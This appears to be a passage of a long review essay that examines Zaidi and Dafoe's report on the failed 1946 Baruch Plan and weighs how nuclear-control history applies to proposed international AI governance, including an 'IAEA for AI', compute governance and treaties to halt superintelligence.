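In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, and 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. These views are compatible, since someone may expect a secret to get out and still see no reason to give it away, but Zaidi and Dafoe present them as being in tension.

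The polls from that October are more awkward for advocates of international control. Only 17 per cent favoured control through the Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. The public preferred a promise to an institution that would enforce it, a position closer to the Gromyko Plan than to anything the United States proposed.

Zaidi and Dafoe advise advocates to run publicity campaigns, recruit well-known supporters and make arguments that appeal to ordinary people. Opponents can do the same, and the spy stories suggest that appeals to fear may persuade people more easily.

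The atomic scientists, many of them Manhattan Project veterans, were the best campaigners of the period. After the war they formed groups to press for civilian and international control. About thirty of them went to Washington between October and December 1945 to lobby and give interviews and radio talks, and they had much more influence than their numbers would suggest. Oppenheimer, the most famous of them, taught the other members of the Acheson-Lilienthal group the physics they needed and then wrote most of the plan. The group relied on him heavily, and few of its other members could judge whether his hopes for denaturing were sound.

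Officials often found the scientists naive. After meeting some of them in 1946, the diplomat George Kennan called them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Zaidi and Dafoe want experts to study politics and look for allies, which they think may do more good than slightly more research. As a warning, they cite Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman in October 1945. They write that Truman afterwards called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policymaking.

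Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) compares the surviving accounts of Truman's meeting with Oppenheimer. Truman asked when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Oppenheimer said he didn't know, and Truman said, "Never." Oppenheimer then made a remark about blood on his hands, or on the scientists' hands, which annoyed the president. But the "cry baby" insult comes from a May 1946 memo, which Truman wrote after Oppenheimer sent him a letter objecting to a planned bomb test on naval ships.

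The bad meeting may have made Truman less willing to listen to Oppenheimer, but it did not end Oppenheimer's influence on policy. He did his most influential work, on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, in the months between the meeting and the memo. In 1947 he became chairman of the committee that advised the new US Atomic Energy Commission.

The scientists did much better on domestic law. They helped to draft a bill to put American atomic energy under a civilian commission, and Truman signed it in August 1946. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, thinks the scientists spent far more energy on this in 1946 than on analysing the plans for international control. That may have been a sensible choice, because Congress could settle the domestic question without Soviet agreement.

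### Baruch's appointment

No one was clearly in charge of American atomic policy. Congressional committees, the State Department, the military and various advisers all competed to make it. Bush complained in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized".

Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946, the month the Acheson-Lilienthal group finished its report, and soon regretted the choice. He gave Baruch the power to make policy, which undercut the State Department and the experts who had just written a plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy.

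Zaidi and Dafoe treat Truman's choice of Baruch as a prime example of muddle, because he made it largely to please Congress and conservatives. But the choice also follows their own advice about coalitions. Byrnes had just failed partly because he ignored Congress, and a treaty would have needed two-thirds of the Senate. Truman was correcting Byrnes's mistake, though he could have found a negotiator who knew more about the subject.

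### The advocates of preventive war

While only the United States had the bomb, some Americans and Britons wanted to use force to keep it that way. They included generals such as Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, and the internationalist Ely Culbertson. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war, and one listener remembered him recommending a nuclear attack. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed by the United States, an idea perhaps similar to pre-war proposals for a League air force.

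Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The American public was tired of war and wanted the troops home. The Soviet army could probably have overrun Europe and held it for at least a year. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it did not know where to drop them. Many officials also thought that diplomacy and the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, could contain the Soviet Union.

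Overconfidence helped as well. Officials who expected the monopoly to last for years had little reason to start a war to protect it, so Groves's bad estimate may have made a strike less likely. Among the things that could have made one realistic, the report lists better intelligence about Soviet plants and a more alarmed view of Soviet progress. (It also says that Truman himself briefly considered a strike after the Soviet hydrogen bomb test of 1953, but he had left office that January.)

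If American leaders had known in 1947 that a Soviet bomb was two years away, some would have wanted to negotiate harder and others to attack, which complicates the report's advice on secrecy.

### What can better process achieve?

Much of the report's advice is about process, such as sharing information, consulting experts, building coalitions and working on public opinion. But Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, any one of which would have been enough. If they are right, following this advice in 1946 would not have saved the plan.

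The advice may still be useful where the obstacles are smaller. A poorly chosen negotiator can lose an agreement that both sides want, even if there was no such agreement for Baruch to lose. But the 1946 negotiations can't show how often this happens. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that they have a sample of one, and tell readers to learn from how people formed beliefs and made decisions instead of relying on the outcome. This is a reasonable way to use a single case, but the recommendations are closer to hypotheses than to findings, because nobody can tell from a failed negotiation whether a broader coalition would have made it succeed.

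Better process could also have improved decisions that did not depend on Moscow. With accurate figures, the military could have based its war plans on the bombs it had, and officials would have had a better idea of how much time they had to bargain before the monopoly ended.

Almost all of the advice, however, concerns the American side. Public campaigns and scientific lobbying could influence the Senate, but Stalin decided Soviet atomic policy largely by himself. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to reach him with an open "Letter to Stalin" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Nobody delivered the letter to Moscow directly, and the US Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for negotiating with a foreign government.

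The imbalance partly reflects the sources. Zaidi and Dafoe draw mainly on other historians' books and articles, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, which they call the most detailed and reliable account. Herken's book is about the United States during its atomic monopoly, and he had also written an article on the illusion of the "atomic secret". That may help explain why Groves and secrecy get so much attention. For the Soviet side, Zaidi and Dafoe rely on a handful of historians, including Holloway. A similar study based on Soviet archives might have found different lessons, perhaps about how advisers get unwelcome facts to a dictator.

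Of the possible changes in process, an earlier start is the most likely to have mattered. Stimson explained the problem of controlling the bomb to Truman in April 1945, but little serious work followed until after Hiroshima, because few people knew about the project and those who did were busy with the war. By the time the State Department had a detailed plan, Stalin's crash programme had been running for seven months.

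## How far do the lessons hold for AI, and for an "IAEA for AI"?

Zaidi and Dafoe write that none of the historical cases gives "a clean analogy" to AI. They chose the Baruch Plan because policymakers took atomic energy seriously as soon as they learned of it, and many influential people thought it threatened human survival. States were competing to develop it, and the science was difficult and moving fast. The period was also a rare one in which people inside the only government with a powerful technology considered giving it up. Their next choice would be aviation, for which they cite a 2011 article by Zaidi.

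They then list seven ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology.

| | Nuclear technology | AI, as they saw it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it? | Governments paid for it and controlled it. | Mostly private companies, which will probably carry on whatever governments do. |
| How secret is it? | Governments guarded it closely, though scientists knew the basic physics. | It is more public, more international and more widely held. |
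| How widely do people use it? | It had few sites and an uncertain economic value. | It is already a major economic technology, with lower barriers to entry. |
| How easy are the risks to see? | Anyone can understand what a bomb does. | The accident risks are subtle, depend on theory or sound fantastic. |
| How hard is it to make safe? | Bombs and power stations do not adapt. | AI systems are complex and adaptive. |
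| How hard is it to verify? | Other countries can detect tests and missile deployments from outside. | Outsiders have less to detect, and controlling the supply chain would disrupt more industry. |
| When does having more stop helping? | Once a state can strike back after any attack. | At no obvious point. |

The last two rows describe a later nuclear age than the one the report covers. In 1946 there were no intercontinental missiles and no Soviet tests, and many American policymakers were so sure of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect such tests. Nobody yet knew how many bombs would be enough. On both points early atomic energy was more like AI than Zaidi and Dafoe's comparison suggests, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty.

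They also compare the two periods. The atomic negotiations followed a catastrophic war and the destruction of two cities, while negotiations over AI may not follow a comparable shock. But they thought the great powers of 2021 had less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union, and knew more about each other. On this view, AI is harder to control than atomic energy, but the political setting is easier. Since the 1946 negotiations failed mainly for political reasons, efforts to control AI won't necessarily go worse.

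A single case also can't settle the question, since Zaidi and Dafoe think one large shock to the people making decisions could have changed the result. (This is hard to reconcile with their view that the failure was overdetermined.) Neither opponents nor advocates of an AI treaty can therefore rely on 1946, whether as proof that such treaties fail or, because the talks got so far, as a sign that the next ones will succeed.

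### What has changed since 2021

Companies still lead the development of AI. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the atomic scientists' campaign, published the views of a roundtable on AI and nuclear weapons (FAS 2026). Participants thought the private sector overwhelmingly drove AI research, and saw no international mechanism for governing it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, with only financial and physical limits to slow them.

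In September 2026 President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Some industry leaders linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has a commercial interest in pressing ahead. Those who want a slowdown probably have motives as mixed as those of the Americans who backed the Baruch Plan.

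The claim that AI is more open than atomic energy looks weaker than it did. Many advanced models are still at least partly open, and anyone can download and modify them. But AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) until 2040, includes making all AI research public. This suggests that companies don't already publish all of it. If important research is secret, Zaidi and Dafoe's lesson about Groves applies more directly than their own comparison suggests, except that the people who can win an argument by citing secret information may now work for a company.

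Governments have also begun to pay attention without an AI Hiroshima. In September 2026 AFP expected AI to dominate the leaders' week at the UN (*Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, Digital Journal, 2026). In November the Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a special summit on AI safety in Barbados that he wanted a multilateral framework with credible independent oversight by the following year. His proposal is weaker than what the UN had in 1946, when a commission already had two rival plans before it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had made a similar complaint after the September speeches, when he welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026).

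The hopeful part of Zaidi and Dafoe's comparison, the better relations between great powers, has held up least well. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania and RAND, predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as part of a broader rivalry. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement. The two countries still trade and know far more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in Stalin's time, but this has not yet led to negotiations like those in the UNAEC.

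### Inspection or ownership?

Most people who bring nuclear history into the AI debate are thinking of the IAEA, not the Authority that Lilienthal's consultants designed. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It does not run the plants it inspects, and it has never taken a bomb from a state that had one. The consultants distrusted inspection and advised against roughly the job the IAEA does, so they proposed that the Authority own the dangerous plants.

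The two designs also address different fears. An inspectorate like the IAEA mostly keeps newcomers from acquiring what the leading states already have, so it would suit someone who worries about AI spreading to terrorists or small hostile states. Preventing an American or Chinese company from building a system nobody can control would require limits on the leading states themselves, which the IAEA never placed on the nuclear powers.

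In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and Guterres soon supported the idea, as Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the IAEA as an example. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sets out a more detailed proposal, in which countries would first regulate AI at home according to how much compute it uses, possibly with risk assessments and approval before training, reports on how data centres are used, and checks before release. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. A government might find it easier to accept inspectors checking its own regulator's work than foreign ownership of its data centres.

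President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 as a way to share civilian nuclear technology and stop weapons from spreading. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues that he also wanted to make nuclear development legitimate despite its risks, draw public attention away from the bomb and shape the emerging world order. In her view, building this kind of regulation is always partly a claim to leadership. If she is right, the same applies when the head of an AI company proposes a regulator, although the IAEA has turned out to be useful despite Eisenhower's mixed motives.

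Critics objected to the comparison almost at once. In June 2023, Afina and Lewis argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the British institute Chatham House, that the two technologies were too different for the nuclear model to work well. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give three reasons against the model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is in weapons. AI also has no ingredient that a few states can withhold from others. Finally, a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas AI gives more advantage as it improves.

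The last reason holds for most AI, but Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting lead. They set this aside because they consider superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept. OpenAI's proposal was about superintelligence, so much of the disagreement is about whether such systems are coming. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, Vermeer (2024) says nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes great resources to build and depends on physical assets that outsiders can monitor. AI with minimal risks could be governed more like the internet.

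Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which came out of the Chicago conference of 1944. That example supports their case, since a modest body has lasted where grander plans failed. But Zaidi's internationalists wanted to stop bombing, which a body that makes rules for civil aviation could not do.

Röhrlich also questions two common arguments against the analogy. One is that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Röhrlich points out that states drew this line through long technical and political negotiation, and that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where it is. The other argument is that Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But several of the people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not stop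 the spread, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build.

### Could chips take the place of uranium?

Nuclear inspectors count plutonium and enriched uranium. AI inspectors would need something similar to count, and the best candidate is advanced chips. Nvidia dominates their design, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Supporters of "compute governance" argue that a government or agency could use this narrow supply chain to find out who is training the largest models.

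Horowitz and Kahn doubt that the chain will stay narrow. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite tight controls, and Chinese companies have strong incentives to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) summarises a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues that favours compute governance but notes two weaknesses. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they do not give off radiation. Also, anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can copy them, and nuclear technology has no close equivalent.

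The uranium precedent offers limited reassurance for compute governance, because ore did not stay scarce. Chips are harder to produce than uranium ore is to mine, so the bottleneck may last longer, but a treaty that depends on it needs a plan for when it ends. Perhaps the agency could use the early years to set up data centre inspections, which would still work when more countries make chips.

Denaturing, Oppenheimer's technical fix for reactor fuel, also has an AI version. Hatz describes Hickey's argument, based on the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, that inspectors will need technical ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones. If engineers can provide these, a treaty could leave most of the AI industry alone; otherwise, inspectors will have to judge what a company intends to do with its data centre, as the consultants of 1946 feared they would have to judge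 national reactors. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the IAEA's methods one at a time to see which might carry over to AI.

### What others have made of the report

Zaidi's contribution to the debate over an IAEA for AI is his 2021 report with Dafoe, which others have used. The report has had some attention outside the field. *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (April 2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called it "exactly the kind of work people should be doing", and GovAI's page for the report mentions a *Financial Times* op-ed that discussed it.

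Hatz provides the best overview of how researchers use the nuclear analogy. She searched academic databases, the web and reference lists for English-language work that explicitly drew on nuclear history, theory or institutions to give advice about AI, and found 43 studies. They cover the early years of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

Hatz argues that critics of the analogy mostly attack the idea of copying nuclear institutions, while researchers often use it for other things:

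- It gives them concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from seeking AI dominance because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure.
- It warns them about what may fail, and here a difference between the technologies can itself be the lesson.
- It makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously.

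In her review, Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe mainly for the last two purposes. She cites them on the harm secrecy can do to deliberation and trust, the failure of the Baruch Plan, and the brief period when people were willing to consider radical proposals. She also repeats their warning about relying on one case.

Her argument convincingly describes what researchers do, but we can't use it to judge how often they are right, because she excluded work that made no recommendations or that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case. Someone who studied the history and decided it had nothing to offer AI policy would be unlikely to appear among the 43.

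Hatz is also less careful about the 1940s. She groups the report with studies of the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, though most of it covers later events. She also writes that Bohr, like the Acheson-Lilienthal group, proposed giving an international organisation control of raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous work. Bohr's memorandum left out raw materials, and readers who miss this difference may overlook a much more modest proposal.

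Boudreaux and colleagues draw a narrower lesson from the Baruch Plan in a 2025 RAND report, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*. According to Hatz, they conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent, and that rivals will not think an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

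The point about fairness fits the order of stages in the Baruch Plan, though Stalin might still have rejected a fairer plan. The NPT comparison is less helpful to people who fear superintelligence. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, when both superpowers had had large arsenals for years. If the danger is that the first superintelligent system escapes control, governments can't wait until two of them have such a system before they agree on a treaty.

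### An international monopoly, or a halt

Some researchers have returned to the 1946 idea of an international monopoly. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare it with two alternatives. The first is an expanded NPT, in which only some states have advanced AI but share its benefits and accept rules on its use. They think this may be a necessary foundation but may work less well than it did for nuclear weapons. The second is to restrict everyone and verify compliance. This would cover more of the risks, but the verification problems may have no technical solution. They also find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They therefore turn to an international monopoly, while acknowledging how much sovereignty states would have to give up.

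A monopoly is attractive for AI for the same reasons it appealed to Lilienthal's consultants, but its boundary would be harder to draw because banks, hospitals and shops all depend on data centres, while a uranium mine had few customers. An international body could probably own only the largest training facilities, and somebody would still have to inspect the rest.

Other proposals would stop the work altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a treaty to hold back superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It accepts that the United States would lose its technological lead, that verification might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. The first two resemble risks that, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, worried American officials in 1946. In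 June 2026, Miotti argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is probably true, but the governments of 1946 had no interest in a nuclear war either, and they still failed to agree on international control.

A halt avoids the dispute between Baruch and Gromyko over when the United States would destroy its bombs. If governments stop before anyone has built a superintelligence, nobody has to hand one over. The country in the lead still gives up more, but both sides could stop on the same day.

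Enforcement would be as difficult as it was for Baruch. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as responses to a violation. *AI 2040* goes further and has countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". These ideas resemble George Eliot's ultimatum of 1949, although a threat that all parties have agreed to in advance may be less likely to start a war. "Racing Toward Clarity", a Perry World House paper by Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development, rather than a slowdown, could make relations between states more stable.

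The most literal revival of the Baruch Plan is the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, led by Rufo Guerreschi, which wants a treaty between the United States and China. Guerreschi says its campaign targets about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to co-lead the effort. This is close to Zaidi and Dafoe's advice to win over realists, but even if the campaign persuaded Trump, it would still have to find terms that China could accept.
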